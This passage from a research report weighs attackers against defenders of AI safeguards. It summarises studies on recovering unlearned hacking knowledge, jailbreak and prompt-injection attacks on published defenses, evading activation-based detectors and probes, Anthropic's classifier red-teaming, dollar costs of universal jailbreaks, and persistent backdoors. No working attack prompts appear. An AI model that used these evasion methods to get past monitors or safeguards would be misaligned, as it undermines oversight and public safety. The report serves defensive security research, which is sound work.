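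Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to find out where the knowledge had gone, and found that it was hidden in two ways. In some models, text about hacking set off a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the calculation, much as a trigger sets off a backdoor. Methods that looked very successful on the ordinary test worked this way. Other models seemed to reach the answer partway through their layers, and the last layers then suppressed it.

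The researchers checked these explanations by changing the models. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. With two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction had a larger effect, raising the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

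This work probably helps defenders more than attackers. Returning neurons to their earlier state requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that copy already has the knowledge. Attackers also have a method that needs no interpretability. In 2024, Deeb and Roger took models that had been through unlearning and trained them on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. The models then recovered other facts that couldn't be deduced from the first ones, reaching 88 percent of their original accuracy. A developer who might have released a model because of its low test score now has a reason to look further.

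The 14 models may not have retained everything, because recognizing the right answer among four is easier than using the knowledge in a real attack. The other nine may still retain knowledge in a form this test doesn't detect.

Hidden knowledge can also be a problem for closed models. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that seemed to have forgotten something on standard tests could still be made to recall it when researchers changed the questions and prompted them strategically. An outsider can vary questions without seeing the weights. But the owner of a closed model can at least still correct failed unlearning after release.

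### How far open models trail

An attacker who needs a surrogate wants an open-weight model that resembles the target, so the lag between open and closed models matters. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got as far as a closed model from about seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also puts the model four months behind on hacking, and six months behind overall.

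Later estimates differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October), the research group Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Because these estimates come from different tests, they don't establish that the lag is still shrinking. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

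The sooner open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the longer attackers can use one as a comparable surrogate while the closed model is in service. Suppose a closed model stays in service for a year. If open-weight models take ten months to catch up, attackers have a surrogate for the last two months. If open-weight models take four months, attackers have one for the last eight months.

Models with similar ability can still have different weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues audited two Phi models from the same developer, and each largely resisted the method that worked on the other. Refusal depends on safety training, which differs between companies even when their models get the same benchmark scores. The lag therefore limits how good a surrogate can be, but it doesn't predict how well attacks will transfer from it. The inputs that Winninger and colleagues found hardly transferred.

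A short lag also makes closed models less worth attacking. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. An attacker who can wait four months may be able to download a model that can do the same task, and it may be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Attacking a closed model through a surrogate is most valuable when the closed model can do something that no open-weight model can, but that is also when the available surrogates resemble it least.

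## Whether defenses survive attackers who adapt

The owner of a closed model can repair it after each attack, but a repair helps little if attackers get around it within days. The case for attackers depends on most defenses failing once attackers study them, and the case for defenders depends on some repairs lasting. Researchers have repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times, first with image classifiers, then with programs that play Go, and more recently with language models.

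### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training is one of the oldest defenses, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The attacker can add any change δ from an allowed set S, such as all changes too small for a person to notice. L measures how wrong the network's answer is. In the inner problem (max), the attacker looks for the change that makes L as large as possible. In the outer problem (min), the developer looks for the weights that make this worst-case L as small as possible on average over all pictures (E).

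Suppose a developer can choose between two versions of a network, and an attacker has three attacks. The numbers are invented losses.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Version B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A developer who tests only against attack 1 will choose version A, and an adaptive attacker will then switch to attack 2. Using the min-max formula, the developer would choose version B, which protects only against attacks in S, and only if the developer finds the worst of them during training. S is much harder to define for a chatbot than for a picture, because someone looking for a jailbreak can write anything.

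Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks correctly labeled 89 percent of handwritten digits but only 46 percent of small photos from ten categories. They also found that a network must be much larger to withstand attacks than to label unaltered pictures.

### Image classifiers and Go programs

Some defenses for image classifiers failed once attackers adapted to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year, each described as able to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven worked mainly by depriving attackers of useful gradients, which made the usual attacks fail but left the networks' weaknesses in place. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47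 percent accuracy under attack, about what they had reported.

Athalye and colleagues succeeded against the seven defenses because they understood why those defenses seemed to work. They identified three ways of spoiling gradients and found a way around each. They understood the defenses rather than what the networks had learned, but their success shows that one good explanation can help an attacker defeat several defenses.

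Exaggerated claims remained common. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later study in which Croce and Hein ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models and found that most of the published results were more than 10 percentage points too high. It also cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at various strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the attack.

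Attackers have succeeded even in Go, which should be easier to defend because the best programs play far better than any person and an attacker can only make legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained to exploit one opponent, that regularly beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop.

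KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions of this kind, and KataGo gradually became immune to the adversary. After further training, the adversary started winning again, but it needed more compute than before to reach a given win rate. The researchers thought that much more defensive training of this sort might eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

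In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo's defense would survive an attacker who adapts. Retraining KataGo had reduced the original adversary's win rate to zero. They then retrained the adversary with 8 percent of the compute used for the defense, and its win rate rose to 92 percent. Win rates also depend on how much KataGo searches before each move. The table shows how newly adapted adversaries did against successive versions of KataGo when it searched a lot.

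| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The repair made KataGo harder to beat, but the gains stopped even though its developer kept adding new losing positions to its training. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version and won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps.

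Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving. The final defender almost always beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 steps. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute, won 81 percent at 512 steps. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 steps, so the defender had gained some protection.

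They conclude that the offense-defense balance in Go seems to favor attackers, but also that stopping any fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them. This is compatible with the 5 percent figure if, as seems likely, the defender's total in that figure includes the compute used to make the program good at Go.

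The adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, so interpretability played no part in these attacks. Interpretability might have helped the defense. KataGo learned to handle the variations of the loops it had trained on but lost to new ones, even though people easily learn to recognize the loops in all their variations. In Anderson's account, defenders beat stack overflows with tools that worked against the whole class of attacks, and nobody had an equivalent for KataGo.

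### Twelve defenses for language models

Carlini also helped repeat the exercise for language models, with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), they attacked 12 published defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

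"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defenses against four kinds of attacker: programs that follow gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an automated search that keeps improving its best attempts, and people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

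The table shows results for prompt injections against agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive attack is the automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts per task. The last column shows how well the agents did their ordinary work.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts until success | Ordinary tasks completed |
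|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard always stopped the fixed attack, but not always the adaptive one. PIGuard still helped, since the adaptive attack failed on 29 percent of tasks and usually needed more attempts on the rest. But it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The underlying model mattered as well. With no added defense, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive one succeeded on 75 percent of tasks.

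People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

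### What attackers gain from seeing inside

One of the 12 defenses, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), came out of research on models' internals. The training pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward a right angle with their original values. In the earlier toy model, activations of (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which are at a right angle to the originals because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The changed activations no longer lead to a harmful answer, so the model produces gibberish or a refusal. A second part of the training keeps its activations on harmless text the same.

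Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because they reasoned that a harmful answer depends on the same activations whichever attack produces it. On Llama-3-8B, the method reduced the average success rate across nine attacks and one test without an attack from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. For the one interpretability-guided attack among the nine, which changes the model's activations directly, the rate fell from 91 to 9 percent.

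About a month after the defense became public, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 percent success rate after a few simple changes to one of the other attacks in the original tests. That attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so it requires white-box access, and Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong. But Nasr and colleagues also reached 100 percent using reinforcement learning and ordinary text. Their attacking model was given a description of how the defense worked and learned from the defended model's outputs, not its activations.

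Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend working with text directly. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defenses, where gradients succeeded 96 percent of the time and reinforcement learning 98 percent. Attackers therefore didn't need to see inside a model to defeat most of these defenses, including one built on the model's internals. Knowing how the defense worked was often more useful. For example, the search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of the defense's design and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge.

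Interpretability can still help attackers. In Winninger and colleagues' work, a gradient-based search succeeded on the Llama models because it used an explanation of the model. Nasr and colleagues' results show that attackers have good substitutes for interpretability, as the case for defenders assumes. But they tried no attacks that used interpretability, so their results don't show how much it would have added.

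Interpretability seems to help attackers most when the defense itself relies on it. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, blocks a request if the model's activations express both a harmful-content concept and a jailbreak concept strongly enough. Its developers had reported that a standard type of attack never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, even when modified to target those concepts. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that simple variations on that attack did not work consistently. But an attack designed around the model's refusal direction and JBShield's own measure of harmfulness succeeded 46 percent of the time on average and 53 percent at best, and recalibrating the detector did not stop it.

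Derya and Sunar then used what they had learned to build a new detector. It compares a request's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and positions, and flags patterns that neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones produce. They attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, and their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and used 13 times as much compute. If the comparison is with their earlier attack, each success took roughly 100 times as much compute as before. An attacker has to suppress the model's refusal without leaving an unusual pattern, and these two aims conflict.

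This is the clearest example of interpretability helping first the attacker and then the defender. But Derya and Sunar tested their defense against their own attacks, and JBShield had also looked unbeatable until other people tried to break it. Other detectors of this type have done badly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers who knew about HiddenDetect, which also reads activations, cut its detection rate to nearly zero on two older open-weight models.

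### Four versions of one defense

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the longest public record of a company repairing a deployed defense. These are separate models that monitor conversations with Claude and block harmful ones, mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow.

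According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early prototype withstood jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much compute. The improved version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent on 10,000 artificial attempts. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version used 23.7 percent more compute and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

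*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then changed its defense. The original system had one classifier for the user's requests and another for Claude's answers, and testers learned to exploit the fact that neither covered the whole exchange. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50 percent more compute, so in the next version a small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because the larger one makes the final decision.

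In the fourth version, a probe replaces the small classifier. At each token t it calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ stands for Claude's activations at that token, taken from every layer. W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. In the toy model, W was (0.6, 0.8), and a threshold of 3.9 corresponds to b = −3.9. The average harmful request scores 6.4 − 3.9 = 2.5, which σ turns into 0.92. The average harmless one scores −2.5, or 0.08.

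Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't set off an alarm. If fifteen tokens score −2.5 and one scores 8, the average is still about −1.8. The second gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so without this weighting the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turns harmful.

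The probe takes very little computation to run. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's, weighting the two almost equally. The system blocked 0.05 percent of all exchanges.

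Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four versions. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single jailbreak got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight test questions. Costs in the table are relative to the first version.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
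| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the latest system uses about 1 percent of the compute needed to run the model. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop from the original system's rate of 0.38 percent, but the first version in this comparison already refused only 0.073 percent, and the latest refuses slightly more than the two before it.

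The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the versions. If the fourth were no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the third, that chance would be 48 percent. The evidence that the later versions improved on the first is somewhat stronger. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the later versions combined, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favor about 1 time in 20. These calculations treat each query as an independent attempt, but testers send long series of related queries, so the results are even less certain.

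The test conditions also changed. The first version guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the third and fourth versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones to practice on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. The practice questions and higher rewards should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower rewards for narrower jailbreaks may have led testers to report fewer of them.

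Four paid testers found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the first version, one did in the second, and none did in the third or fourth. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers had missed these in hundreds of thousands of queries. They could also have missed some in the fourth version, which they attacked with about a third as many queries.

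Another result came just before the fourth version's trial began on December 1, 2025. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack with no access to the model's internals found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers guarding Sonnet 4.5 on November 27. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took months to develop, and Anthropic has since introduced countermeasures. It is unclear whether the fourth version could withstand the attack.

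Anthropic argues that the probe makes the system safer as well as cheaper to run, because attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. The experience with JBShield and HiddenDetect shows that attackers can manipulate those representations if they can see them. Outsiders can't see Claude's, which may be why the probe is safer on Claude. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, the probe was nearly as accurate as the larger classifier, and the two made different enough mistakes that combining them worked better than using either alone. But nobody had designed the attacks in those exchanges to evade a probe, and the same is true of the data behind the scaling laws for probes.

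Nobody has reported attacking the system with and without the probe under the same conditions. But interpretability clearly reduced the cost of this defense by a factor of eight between the third and fourth versions, with no sign that the system became easier to break. That improves the offense-defense balance for Anthropic even if attackers' costs stayed the same.

### How both results can be right

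*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that nearly every defense fails, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that one defense rarely does, but the two papers measure different things. In the first, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could break a defense at all, and they explicitly did not ask how hard it would be. Their success rates are the share of tasks on which an attack eventually works, often after dozens of attempts. In the second, Cunningham and colleagues count how many serious vulnerabilities testers find per thousand queries.

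A single system can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Suppose each query has a 5.1 in a million chance of revealing a high-risk vulnerability, the rate for Anthropic's latest version. The chance of finding at least one is then about 5 percent after 10,000 queries and more than 99 percent after a million. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic called the system very hard to break and Nasr and colleagues called it broken.

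The attackers also had different information and goals. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers descriptions of the defenses and sometimes a filter's confidence scores, so the attackers could tell when they were getting closer. People who attack Claude's classifiers mostly learn only whether the system blocked them. In the prompt injection tests, an attack succeeded if it got an agent to do one unwanted task, such as sending an email. Anthropic's testers had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to most of eight difficult questions.

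Finally, Nasr and colleagues tested each defense as its developers had published it, and nobody repaired it during the attack. Anthropic can keep repairing its classifiers, as it has done repeatedly, and can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Davies and colleagues point out that their attack set off a great many alarms, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. A defense that fails once in 200,000 tries offers much less protection on an open-weight model, where nobody can limit the attempts.

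## Whether attacks are becoming more expensive

Even a defense that someone eventually breaks can protect people, if breaking it costs more than most attackers can spend. Cost is the third point, after access and adaptation, on which the cases for attackers and defenders differ. The case for defenders is strongest if attacks are becoming more expensive faster than defenses are. Testers have measured what it takes to break commercial models, and researchers have varied the budgets of attackers and defenders in experiments on small models.

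### Hours of expert work

AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get help with biological weapons from two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. But they succeeded with both, and AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

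The two times measure different kinds of work. The experts used an already public weakness to attack the older model but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. A jailbreak has to be invented only once, so if the inventor publishes it and the developer doesn't fix the weakness, the next attacker may again need only minutes. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

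Elsewhere, attacks still take little time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's results, reports that attacks take 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In AISI's analysis of a public competition, models' general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

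A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. A probe on the capable model itself might detect attacks that the monitor misses.

The best-defended systems may have become still harder to break since then. The automated attack that AISI researchers used against Claude's classifiers in November 2025 took months to develop, but that isn't comparable with the 7 hours because the researchers were developing a general method as well as breaking one system.

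### A price for each model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the cost of an attack in dollars. The researchers tested the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

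Each combination went through three rounds of harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To pass in a domain, it had to work on half of 8 requests, then half of 24, then three-quarters of 72. A combination that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Other AI models judged the replies. Compared with human judges on 600 replies, these models missed 24 percent of the real successes and counted 2 percent of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

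The table combines these results with cost estimates from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

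The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work, so an attacker should expect to test more than 330 to find one that does. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they partly reflect what each company charges for queries.

The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to work best against the most robust models. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, stresses that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The lower bound is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker would have to spend.

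Newer models were not always harder to break. Ten expert-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and it had more in total among the random combinations. The two newer models that resisted every combination had predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, that also did, so the test can't show whether the newer models improved.

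Whether attacks are becoming more expensive also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular model. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own models expensive to break with these methods. But an attacker who would accept any of the four models has to pay only the lowest price, which is $58, or $24 for hacking alone. That price wouldn't change if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break. The cheapest model to break may give worse help, however, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

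Knowing which techniques tend to succeed can reduce an attacker's costs. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones, a 12-fold improvement. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the improvement was 26-fold. The expert relied on experience and had no access to the models' internals. A jailbreak on Grok 4.5 costs $58 without interpretability, so interpretability could save an attacker at most that much. It could save far more on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't inspect those models.

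### What happens when both budgets double

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured both attackers' and defenders' effort by the amount of computation used. They turned language models of various sizes into classifiers, for example to sort spam from ordinary email, and trained them adversarially. They then measured how much computation an attacker needed to fool a classifier on 2 percent of the examples it had classified correctly.

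On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c × D^s

D is the compute the defender spends on adversarial training, A is the compute the attacker then needs, and s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, doubling D also doubles A. Howe and colleagues report only that the slope was less than 1 at every model size they studied. The table shows what three possible slopes would mean.

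| Increase in defender's compute | Attacker's increase if s = 0.5 | If s = 0.8 | If s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |

With a slope of 0.5, if the attacker and defender both double their compute, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much as before to keep the same success rate, so the success rate rises. The compute needed for an attack grows, but the compute used for defense grows faster, as in the invented three-year example at the start of this report.

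An earlier talk on this research, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), was more favorable to defenders. Gleave said that a developer could double the attacker's cost by doubling its own, which implies a slope of 1. But Gleave added that defense still cost orders of magnitude more than attack, and called the balance "very offense dominated".

The absolute comparison is less discouraging for defenders than it sounds, because the attacker's figure covers only one input, while training is done once and protects against every later attack. If training takes 10,000 times the resources of one attack, the two sides have spent the same amount after 10,000 attacks. This reasoning works for the attack in the study, which starts afresh on each input, but someone with a universal jailbreak can also spread the resources used to find it over many requests.

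The study also found that c, the starting level, was higher for larger models, which is more hopeful for defenders. Suppose s is 0.5 and a developer doubles its adversarial training while moving to a model with a c 1.5 times as high. The compute needed for an attack then rises to about 2.1 times its previous level (1.4 × 1.5), while the compute spent on adversarial training doubles. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. But part of the increase arises because each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model, and the developer must also pay more to run that model.

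Without adversarial training, size gave much less protection, and spam classifiers more than 50 times larger were sometimes easier to fool. Adversarial training protected best against attacks similar to those used in it. When the researchers changed the attack slightly, larger models kept most of their protection while smaller ones lost more. A bigger change defeated models of every size.

Image classifiers give a longer history. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that accuracy under attack on a standard set of photos rose from 44 percent for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71 percent six years later. It also finds that using more compute for adversarial training brings limited gains. Robustness improved slowly over those six years, and the later network still misclassified almost three in ten photos under attack.

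### How the defender's bill grows

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed Howe and colleagues' public data to find out how much more a developer has to spend on a larger model. Canale preregistered the analysis, meaning that the method was on record before the results were known. The adversarial-training compute needed to bring attack success below 10 percent was roughly

B(N) = a × N^0.60

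where N is the model's size and a is a constant. The 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 4 times as much adversarial training, or between 2.6 and 6 times at the ends of the interval. Its original training takes ten times as much compute, because the models in this family all learned from the same amount of text. As a share of the original training cost, the defender's bill falls by more than half.

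This exponent describes only the defender's costs, so it is consistent with a slope below 1. Defending a larger model can become more affordable for its developer even if attackers gain whenever both sides double their spending.

Other problems may follow different scaling laws. In a preregistered pilot, Canale corrected several kinds of misbehavior in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent relating the correction needed to model size was −0.05 for false answers, so larger models needed no more correction than small ones. It was 0.48 for risky attitudes that models stated about themselves and 0.89 for sycophancy, but the sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to establish whether the correction needed grows more slowly than model size. For false answers and risky attitudes, the correction needed grew faster at the upper end of the size range than the overall exponents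 suggest.

Canale also proves that studies of small models can underestimate later costs if a defender faces several problems whose costs grow at different rates. For example, one problem might cost 10 × N^0.4 to correct and another N^1.2.

| Model size (N) | Slow-growing problem | Fast-growing problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| 100 | 63 | 251 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 158 | 3,981 | 4,140 |

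A researcher who measured only the two smallest models would find an exponent of 0.57 and predict a total of about 570 for the largest, one-seventh of the true figure. Most studies of the resources that attacks and defenses require use small models, so they could easily miss a weakness of this kind.

The pilot also included a planted backdoor. Canale removed it with 128 to 256 training examples when the training used the known trigger, but it survived safety training without the trigger at four of five model sizes. Interpretability could help defenders remove other backdoors this way if it could find unknown triggers, but Harabor and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is still difficult.

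### More training can make attacks cheaper

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs before attacks succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The study tested Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model with a public copy from each stage of its training. The attacks were a gradient-based search, repeated rewriting of the request by another language model, and ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation in trillions of operations. "Never" means the attack didn't succeed on half of the requests within ten steps.

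| Stage of training | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After learning from example answers | never | never | 52 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The model was hardest to attack after training on example answers. Further training then halved the resources the template attack needed. A developer who compared only the base model with the final one would see a large gain in resistance and miss that an intermediate version was harder to attack.

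Extra safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised the compute needed for rewriting from 31 to 45 trillion operations, but it also raised the share of requests on which the gradient search succeeded within ten steps from 36 to 67 percent. The compute needed also varied by subject. In the safety-trained version, the most demanding kind of harmful request took about five times as much compute as the least demanding.

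Model size again protected against some attacks more than others. The gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. The larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the gradient search takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, since the attacker needed only about a third more steps.

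None of these cost studies tests interpretability. AISI and FAR.AI worked without access to the models' internals, while Howe and colleagues and Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradients, which require white-box access but no explanation of how the model works. On the final version of Tulu3, the gradient search cost about 20 times as much as templates, which need no white-box access, so guidance from interpretability would have to make the search about 20 times cheaper just to match them. Winninger and colleagues reported savings on that scale, but on smaller models.

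### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can save money by preparing inputs on a surrogate. The target was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model standing in for a closed one. The surrogate was the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B according to the paper's results, but a version of Tulu3 according to its methods section. Within ten steps, the prepared inputs worked on 15 percent of the harmful requests. The gradient search succeeded 99 percent of the time when it targeted Qwen2.5-0.5B.

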